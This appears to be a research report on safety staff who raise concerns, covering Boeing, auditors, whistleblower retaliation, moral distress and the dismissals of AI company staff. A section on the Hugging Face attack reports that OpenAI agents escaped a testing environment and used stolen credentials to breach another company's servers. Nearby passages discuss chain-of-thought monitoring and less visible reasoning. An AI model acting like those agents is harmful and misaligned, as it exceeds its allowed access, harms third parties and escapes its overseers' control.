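The improvement in 2022 may be partly due to the change of surveyor and new questions. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* also gives a higher figure for pressure in 2019, 44%. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of the Boeing employees in a mid-2021 FAA survey raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. By 2022, more of the delegated staff feared retaliation than reported interference, so fear may last longer than the pressure that caused it.

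Congress also ordered an independent review by an expert panel, whose findings were published in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. After more than 250 interviews, the panel concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by separating the delegated unit from the design teams, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Company supervisors, who influenced engineers' pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audits of those engineers' work for the FAA. Despite the new structure, some engineers still answered to their old supervisors in practice.

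The panel also found that managers could investigate safety reports from their own chain of command. Employees did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel based much of this on interviews, which can reveal weak points but can't show how often retaliation occurs. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working, but Boeing did not supply any.

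The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Pressure had continued while the panel was at work. The FAA found that, sometime between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the member had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the required standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations in January 2026, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). In a May 2024 staff survey obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

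More recent evidence is encouraging but limited. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing for all aircraft of both types. However, Boeing's staff presumably knew the FAA was watching, and the comparison did not measure whether they felt pressed. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that 79% of employees were proud to work there, but gives no figure for undue pressure.

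### Auditors under pressure

Financial auditors have similar conflicts of interest. The company whose accounts they check pays their firm, and junior auditors need the approval of senior ones. In 2001 Alan Lord and Todd DeZoort published an experiment in which 171 auditors considered whether to sign off an account balance that was materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to mislead investors. They were more willing to sign off when a superior pressed them to, but pressure from colleagues of the same rank had no clear effect.

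The auditors in Lord and DeZoort's study were responding to a written case, so they could not lose a promotion or be sued over their answers. In 2006, DeZoort and other colleagues found that some management accountants would change a budget against company policy when a superior pressed them. Those who gave in held themselves less responsible for the result, much as Milgram would have expected.

Dependence can also affect what auditors believe. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, although nobody had pressed them to. Protection from retaliation would make no difference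 to an auditor whose judgement had shifted in this way, because the auditor would have no concern to raise.

The best evidence from real work comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of plants, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, which suggests that auditors had been able to measure pollution correctly before the change. The plants also cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they could not separate the effect of who paid the auditors from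 the effect of the rechecks.

### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion, done to someone for raising a concern. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined how often it happened to 30 whistleblowers picked at random from published lists of notable cases. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and a fifth involved safety violations. At least 17 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and the evidence on three others was unclear, so Beri and Baker put the rate at 57–67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly.

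Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17–30%. Half first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, which suggests that many escalated after earlier reports had failed.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, though often mixed with others. At least a third bore a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. Many had to overcome fear of retaliation, social pressure or doubt that anyone would act, and each was present in at least 40% of cases. Beri and Baker compared several sources for each case because whistleblowers have reason to present their motives as noble, but motives inferred from press coverage remain uncertain.

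These percentages don't apply to everyone who raises a concern. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and includes only successful reports. It leaves out people who reported without effect and those who never reported. Retaliation can also make a case famous. If 22% of all whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and a case with retaliation were five times as likely to become well known, the share of well-known cases involving retaliation would be (0.22 × 5) / (0.22 × 5 + 0.78), or about 59%.

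Surveys of ordinary employees often find lower rates, but not always. In a large Australian study published in 2008, about 22% of public servants who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those whose employers had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. In surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative and its predecessor, the share of people who said they faced retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 22% in 2011 to 79% in 2020. Changes in the questions probably explain part of that rise. Reported rates also depend on whether people count being shunned as retaliation or only being dismissed. None of these surveys separates out safety staff, who may face less retaliation because reporting is their job,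 or more because they do it repeatedly.

### When safety staff prevail

A NASA decision in February 2009 is a counterexample to Challenger. Managers met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to launch. A valve had broken on the previous shuttle flight, and engineers could not yet say how much damage a loose fragment might do. This time the engineers did not have to prove that the valve would fail, and after meeting for nearly 14 hours, the managers postponed the launch. Engineers ran more tests, and Discovery flew safely in March.

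In 2002 Scott Sullivan, the finance chief of the telecoms company WorldCom, asked Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, to postpone an audit that was close to exposing false entries. Although Sullivan was her superior, Cooper continued the audit and took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee. The board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion.

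Frances Kelsey was less exposed because she worked for the regulator, as a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration. She repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, although the company applying to sell it complained to her superiors. The company did not control her pay, and the law let her demand more evidence of safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

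Nobody knows how often safety staff persuade their managers, because there is seldom an inquiry when a manager agrees to replace a part before anyone is hurt.

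## How do guilt, moral distress and burnout affect later decisions?

Bob Ebeling and Roger Boisjoly, engineers at Thiokol, warned the right people against launching the Challenger shuttle, but the launch went ahead. Thirty years later, Ebeling told the American radio network NPR that he still blamed himself. Boisjoly left the company and went on to lecture on engineering ethics.

Most professionals go back to the same kind of work after their warnings fail, after they make a serious mistake, or after they have to carry out a decision they believe is wrong. Each experience may affect what they do the next time they see a danger. Researchers study the aftermath under the terms "second victim", "moral distress", "moral injury" and "burnout".

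### Where the four concepts come from

The physician Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" in a short editorial, *Medical error* (Wu, 2000). He recalled a fellow trainee who had missed signs on a heart tracing that a patient needed emergency surgery. Colleagues went over the case repeatedly and judged the trainee incompetent, while Wu secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, he said that second victims feel in some way responsible for what happened.

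Researchers often measure this trauma with general questionnaires. *North-African doctors as second victims of medical errors*, a survey in Tunisia, used the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, which asks about intrusive memories, avoidance and feeling constantly on edge. *“Second victims” in Covid-19 pandemic* (Zibetti, Scalise and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates of how many health workers become second victims, ranging from 10.4% to 43.3%. The estimates may vary partly because definitions differ. *Mapping the Second Victim Experience Among Western Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites one definition that covers only preventable harm and another that covers any adverse event.

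The concept of moral distress comes from nursing. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton distinguished three kinds of ethical problem that nurses face: uncertainty, dilemmas and moral distress (*The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses*). A nurse facing uncertainty doesn't know what is right, and a nurse facing a dilemma sees good reasons on both sides. A nurse in moral distress knows what is right, but the institution makes it nearly impossible to do. On the Moral Distress Scale-Revised, a common measure, respondents read descriptions of such situations and rate how often each occurs and how much it disturbs them.

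The idea of moral injury grew out of work with soldiers. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay used the term in the 1990s for the harm done when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues broadened it to the sense defined earlier, which also covers a person's own acts. The Moral Injury Events Scale, published in 2013, measures whether military personnel have been through such events and whether the events trouble them.

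Burnout, unlike the other three, can arise without a moral event, for example from a heavy workload. The Maslach Burnout Inventory, first published in 1981, scores exhaustion, detachment and sense of accomplishment separately. People rate statements such as "I feel used up at the end of the workday".

### Where they overlap

Suppose a nurse objects to a dose, gives it under orders, and the patient is harmed. She is morally distressed because she acted against her own judgement, and she is also a "second victim" because she took part in the harm. If the harm to her lasts, she may have a moral injury, and after a few more months of such work she may also have burnout. Guilt can occur in all of these conditions, so a questionnaire that detects guilt doesn't show which one a person has.

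In 2019, Melissa Clarkson of the University of Kentucky called for abandoning the term "second victim" (Fleiss, 2019, *Healthcare Providers Second Victims of Medical Errors*). Clarkson and her co-authors argued that calling clinicians victims makes harm to patients seem like bad luck, when someone could have prevented it. Medicine is moving away from the term, according to The Hospitalist's *When your medical error harmed a patient and you're wracked with guilt*.

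How broadly to define moral distress is disputed. A newer definition, described in *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, requires only a morally challenging event that causes psychological distress, so it includes people who are unsure what is right. This makes results harder to use because it groups unsure nurses, who may need advice, with nurses who are sure but can't act, who need more power.

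The Moral Injury Events Scale mixes what happened to people with how they reacted, so a high score could reflect either. The distinction between moral injury and moral distress is also unclear. *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury* treats brief moral distress as a normal reaction with no lasting effect on how people function. But it argues that health workers faced moral strain so continuously during the Covid-19 pandemic that everyday stressors could no longer be clearly separated from rare injurious events.

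Burnout has been studied far more, but researchers still don't agree on a definition. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes some measures that define burnout mainly as exhaustion and a newer one that adds problems with thinking and controlling emotions.

### Why distress might lead to silence

The earlier decision rule helps separate the ways guilt, moral distress and burnout could affect later decisions. Under this rule, the threshold for speaking up is (C + F) / (r·H + F), which was 25% with the earlier values (C = 5, F = 10, r = 0.5, H = 100).

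Exhaustion raises C, the cost of speaking, because a contested conversation is more draining for someone already worn out. *Employee silence, job burnout and job engagement among teachers* argues that depleted staff avoid speaking up to save their remaining energy. Doubling C raises the threshold to 33%. Detachment lowers H, the weight a person gives to the harm, because a detached nurse cares less about her patients. Halving H raises the threshold to 43%.

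Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, the feeling of having done something bad, from shame, the feeling of being a bad or incompetent person. Guilt tends to make people confess and repair the damage, while shame tends to make them hide. A doctor already ashamed of one mistake would be hurt more by a false alarm, so shame raises F, the extra harm from a false alarm. Doubling F raises the threshold to 36%. Medical training may turn guilt into shame. *Shame, Guilt, and Medical Error in Ann Patchett's State of Wonder* describes a culture of perfection in which a doctor is either excellent or a failure, so it is hard to be seen as a good doctor who made a mistake. But when Colin Wayne Leach and Atilla Cidam pooled earlier studies in 2015, they found that shame was associated with constructive behaviour when people could still put the failure right.

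A failed warning lowers a person's estimate of r, the chance that speaking prevents the harm. Suppose a pharmacist thinks a consultant is equally likely to be someone who acts on 70% of queries or someone who acts on only 10%. Her estimate of r is the average, 0.4, which gives a threshold of 30%. If the consultant ignores her first query, the chance that he is the responsive kind falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Her estimate of r drops to 0.25 and her threshold rises to 43%. After a second ignored query, her estimate of r is 0.16 and her threshold is 58%.

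She has drawn a sensible conclusion from what happened, but once she stops asking, she gets no more evidence. If a more receptive consultant takes over and she assumes he is the same, she may never find out that she is wrong. Psychologists call a similar process learned helplessness. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, a 2026 study, explains that people may stop trying after repeated events they could not control, even when they could make a difference.

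### The crescendo effect

Moral distress may also build up from one episode to the next. The ethicists George Webster and Françoise Baylis gave the name "moral residue" to what people carry with them after they have compromised themselves or been compromised. In 2009 Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that this residue raises the level of distress at which the next episode starts, so each peak is higher than the last. They called this the "crescendo effect".

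A simple model shows what the idea implies. Let b be the distress left over when an episode begins, d the amount that the episode adds, and k the share that remains by the time of the next one. The next starting level is then:

b(next) = k·(b + d)

If each episode adds 10 points of distress and half of the total remains when the next one begins, a person starts successive episodes at 0, 5, 7.5 and 8.75 points, approaching 10. If 90% remains, the starting levels are 0, 9, 17.1 and 24.4, approaching 90. The leftover distress is eventually nine times as high in the second case, even though the episodes are equally bad. On this model, recovery between episodes can matter more than how upsetting any one episode is. The distress eventually levels off unless none of it fades.

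According to *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026), Epstein and Hamric's crescendo can end in three ways: people become numb, object more and more strongly, or burn out and leave. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* describes the numbness as "ethical stillness", in which clinicians stop feeling moral distress to protect themselves. Numbness and departure both leave fewer people raising concerns on the ward, but the theory also allows for some people raising them more forcefully.

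Much of the evidence cited for the crescendo effect does not directly test whether moral distress rises from episode to episode. In a 2026 survey in Serbia, *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams*, staff with more moral distress were also more inclined to leave (a correlation of 0.52). The paper describes this as consistent with the crescendo effect. But staff were surveyed only once, so the results could not show such a rise, and people who already want to leave may remember their work as more distressing. A direct test would have to follow the same people through several episodes and measure their distress in between.

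### Burnout and silence

Much more data supports the link between burnout and silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, the 2021 review by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, also found that burnout was more closely tied to silence than to speaking up. Lainidi and colleagues report the review's correlations with burnout as 0.32 for silence and −0.11 for speaking up. Sherf and colleagues' own six-month study found the same pattern.

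Lainidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 84 studies and 34,975 participants, and found larger correlations between burnout and both silence (0.43) and speaking up (−0.28). Burnout therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in silence and 8% of the variation in speaking up.

The correlation between burnout and silence may be inflated. It was 0.46 with questionnaires about why people stay silent, but 0.27 with questionnaires about what they stay silent about. The first kind covers fear and resignation, which burnt-out people are likely to report anyway. Lainidi and colleagues rated none of the 84 studies good, and the link between exhaustion and silence was stronger in the studies they rated poor than in those they rated fair.

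Most of these studies were also cross-sectional: they measured burnout and silence at the same time. Another 25 measured one before the other but did not record the starting level of the second. Such data can't show whether burnout causes silence, silence causes burnout, or a bad manager causes both. Lainidi and colleagues suggest that reducing silence would lower burnout more than encouraging people to speak would, but this depends on silence being a cause of burnout.

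The one study they classed as longitudinal did address the order of events. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relationships Between Four Differentially Motivated Forms*, Knoll, Hall and Weigelt (2018) surveyed more than 600 German-speaking workers four times, about six weeks apart, asking how far they had stayed silent out of fear, out of resignation, to protect others, or for selfish reasons such as avoiding extra work. The researchers then tested whether burnout in one survey predicted silence in the next among people who had been equally silent before, and whether silence predicted later burnout among people who had been equally burned out before.

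| Sign of burnout | Predicted silence from resignation six weeks later | Predicted silence from fear six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Detachment | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Reduced sense of accomplishment | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so a worker whose sense of accomplishment was one standard deviation lower, for example, scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on resigned silence six weeks later than an otherwise similar colleague. The effects are small, but six weeks is a short time, and both burnout and silence changed little during the study.

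Knoll and colleagues' results fit futility better than exhaustion as an explanation for silence. Feeling ineffective predicted resigned silence most strongly and tiredness least, although the study did not test whether the differences between the three predictors were larger than chance would produce. If this ranking holds, rest alone would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a rested nurse who thinks she achieves nothing still has little reason to speak up.

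Silence also predicted burnout. People who kept quiet out of fear or resignation were slightly more exhausted and detached six weeks later, with effects of 0.05 to 0.09. Silence to protect others or for selfish reasons did not predict burnout in the main analysis. Knoll and colleagues suggest that silence is harmful when people feel forced into it, because they have to suppress what they think and may brood over it afterwards. Burnout and silence could then reinforce each other, although the study was not designed to test this.

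Workers reported their own burnout and silence. The problems they kept quiet about could range from unethical conduct to an inefficient colleague, so the figures may not apply to safety concerns. The statistical method also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. When Knoll and colleagues tried a method better suited to tracking change, it did not fit their burnout data. Their study is still stronger evidence than the many surveys that questioned people only once, and it supports a modest effect of burnout on later silence.

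### What clinicians do after an error

Clinicians commonly feel guilt, remorse, anger and inadequacy after making an error, according to *Medical errors during training*. In 2020 Isolde Busch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of health workers involved in adverse events. They found that 81% had troubling memories, 56% feared making another error and 51% felt guilty. These percentages cover only people who agreed to answer questions about an incident, so they may miss clinicians who were untroubled or too troubled to take part.

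In a study published in 2006, Colin West and colleagues surveyed 184 trainee doctors at the Mayo Clinic every three months. Trainees who reported a major error later had more burnout and a lower quality of life. Trainees with more burnout or less empathy were also more likely to report an error over the next three months. The trainees judged for themselves whether they had made an error, and exhausted people may judge themselves more harshly. The results support a cycle of distress and mistakes, but the study didn't measure whether trainees spoke up, so it doesn't show that either leads to silence.

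In 1991, Wu and his colleagues asked American trainee doctors about their most serious mistake. Wu told AHRQ PSNet that one of them came up to him and apologised, although the survey was supposed to be anonymous. Of the 114 who replied, only 54% had discussed the mistake with the senior doctor in charge, and 24% had told the patient or family. Nearly half had therefore kept the mistake from the person best placed to act on it, though the survey can't show how many did so out of shame.

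In the same survey, doctors who accepted responsibility for the mistake and discussed it were more likely to report constructive changes in how they worked, while those who found their hospital judgmental were more likely to report defensive changes. This fits the distinction between guilt and shame, but it comes from a single survey with a 45% response rate, and conscientious doctors may be more likely both to accept blame and to improve. The fear of another error that Busch and colleagues found could also make one doctor check more carefully and another avoid difficult patients.

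Susan Scott and colleagues found similarly mixed outcomes in a study of 31 health workers, published in 2009. From their interviews, they described six stages of recovery, which Patient Safety Solutions' *More on the Second Victim* (2016) lists. The first five are chaos, intrusive memories, efforts to restore one's integrity, an "inquisition" by the institution, and emotional first aid. In the sixth, moving on, some people left their role, some coped but stayed troubled, and others used the experience to improve care. Support from colleagues may affect which outcome a person has.

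### When distress is a good sign

In terms of Rest's four components, a nurse who feels moral distress has the sensitivity to notice an ethical problem and the judgement to decide what should be done, but something stops her from acting. Somebody who never noticed the problem would feel no such distress, so a low score on a moral distress questionnaire can come from a well-run ward or from one where staff have stopped noticing or caring about ethical problems. Managers who aim only to lower the score could succeed by making staff care less.

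People who feel the most distress may also be the first to leave. *Adverse Moral Selection* considers how numbness and departures change a workforce as a whole. If 50 of 100 clinicians strongly object to bad practice, and 30% of them leave each year compared with 10% of the others, about 17 objectors and 36 others remain after three years. The objectors' share falls from 50% to 32%. New recruits would make this drop smaller. Average distress could fall without anyone feeling better, and a survey of the remaining staff would miss the people who had left.

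People who feel that speaking up is futile do not always stay silent. The experienced staff in the Korean and Malaysian surveys kept speaking up despite feeling this way, perhaps out of professional duty or because some of their warnings had worked.

### Whistleblowers' mental health

Whistleblowers who report outside their organisation often describe severe and lasting distress. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with people matched on sex, age group, education and family situation. On a general measure, 44% of the whistleblowers had severe mental health problems, compared with 7% of the matched group. The figure was 24% among cancer patients and 34% among people unable to work fully because of a disability.

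Because the sample was only 27 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%, but even 25% is well above 7%. Those who had blown the whistle at least four years earlier were no better off than the rest. This suggests that the problems last, although the groups were too small to rule out some recovery.

About 85% of the study's whistleblowers had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales. This is less striking than it looks, because "severe" meant scoring as high as the worst fifth of the population. If the scales were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people (1 − 0.8⁵) would also reach that level on at least one. The scales overlap, so the real share is lower. The stricter measure is more informative, because 48% of the whistleblowers scored as high as the worst 5% of the population on at least one scale, compared with at most about 23% of ordinary people by the same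 calculation.

The sample probably exaggerates the harm. Van der Velden and colleagues recruited through two organisations that advise whistleblowers, and people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to contact them. All the participants had eventually reported outside their employer, which usually means the matter had already gone badly internally. Nobody had measured their mental health beforehand. Van der Velden and colleagues think it very unlikely that more than 80% were already unwell, but some may have been, and the wrongdoing itself may have harmed others before they reported it.

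Research on whistleblowing has similar weaknesses. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, of which 30 were cross-sectional and 26 included Americans. In one study, 84% of whistleblowers reported severe depression or anxiety. In others, some whistleblowers also described benefits, including peace of mind and satisfaction at having made the public aware of the wrongdoing. Qualitative studies reported a wider range of outcomes than surveys did.

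It would also be fairer to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing than with the general population, because those colleagues faced the same choice. They kept their jobs more often, but they may not be well either, since Knoll et al. found that people who stayed silent out of fear became slightly more exhausted.

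## What has happened to AI company staff who raised concerns?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, people at these companies have raised concerns through internal memos, open letters, resignations and anonymous conversations with journalists. A few lost their jobs soon afterwards. They and their employers usually disagree about why, and outsiders can't see the personnel files that might settle it.

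### The disputes of 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in company equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) puts this at 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites an online post claiming that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

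OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to an article reposted on CapEdge. People can usually criticise an employer more freely after leaving, but under OpenAI's old terms, former staff who did so could lose their vested equity.

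OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its secrets better against espionage, especially by China. In an interview described in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #8*, he said that he shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

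OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for a leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He disputes that sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal, but OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

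In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, and six of the others signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

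- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies for more*. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would have to judge whether the other routes had failed and whether the information was about risk rather than a trade secret.

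### The dismissal of a safety executive

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. She had warned that it would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI told her she was fired for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

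The main public evidence of retaliation is the timing, which Sayidali and colleagues place within weeks of her objections. This is suggestive but weak, because a genuine complaint about an executive could also arrive just after she had opposed a launch. OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle it either, since a company that wanted to get rid of a critic would also give an unrelated reason. It would help to know whether the complaint came before her objections and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who had not opposed a launch, but neither is public.

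### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times report. A spokesman said OpenAI took security concerns seriously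 and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

The exchange resembles the one before the Challenger launch. The two employees noticed a danger, judged it serious and told people with the power to act, who replied about the schedule. A programme to encourage speaking up would not have helped, because the employees had already spoken up.

Nobody knows whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That would have left time to intervene, but an attack is easier to catch when the monitors' designers already know it happened. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture "that prioritizes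 growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Open letters and a resignation

Staff have also raised concerns collectively. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI, after Anthropic rejected terms the US government wanted. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The same problem appeared in the smoke-filled room experiment, where people took one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A public list of names shows each employee how many others share a concern.

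A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not call for a pause. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The total soon reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

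The letter is weak evidence that staff will defy their employers, because its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed it, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers despite their leaders' support, while others may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse.

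On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, while Anthropic's recognised the danger but were caught in a race to build powerful AI first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

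Two current Anthropic researchers then publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He attributed continued AI development to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better.

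Hubinger and Marks risked less than they would have at a company that denied the danger, because Amodei had signed a letter about it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a safety lead's statement that the company had no plan for its central problem was unlikely to help the sale.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly expressed alarm while working there. According to thezvi, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

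Balesni and Korbak specialised in chain of thought, the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were co-authors. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

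In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

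Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

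On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

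The researchers say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. By their accounts, it told them these reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
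| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her old access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said publicly an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI also said that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a staff memo, an OpenAI research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

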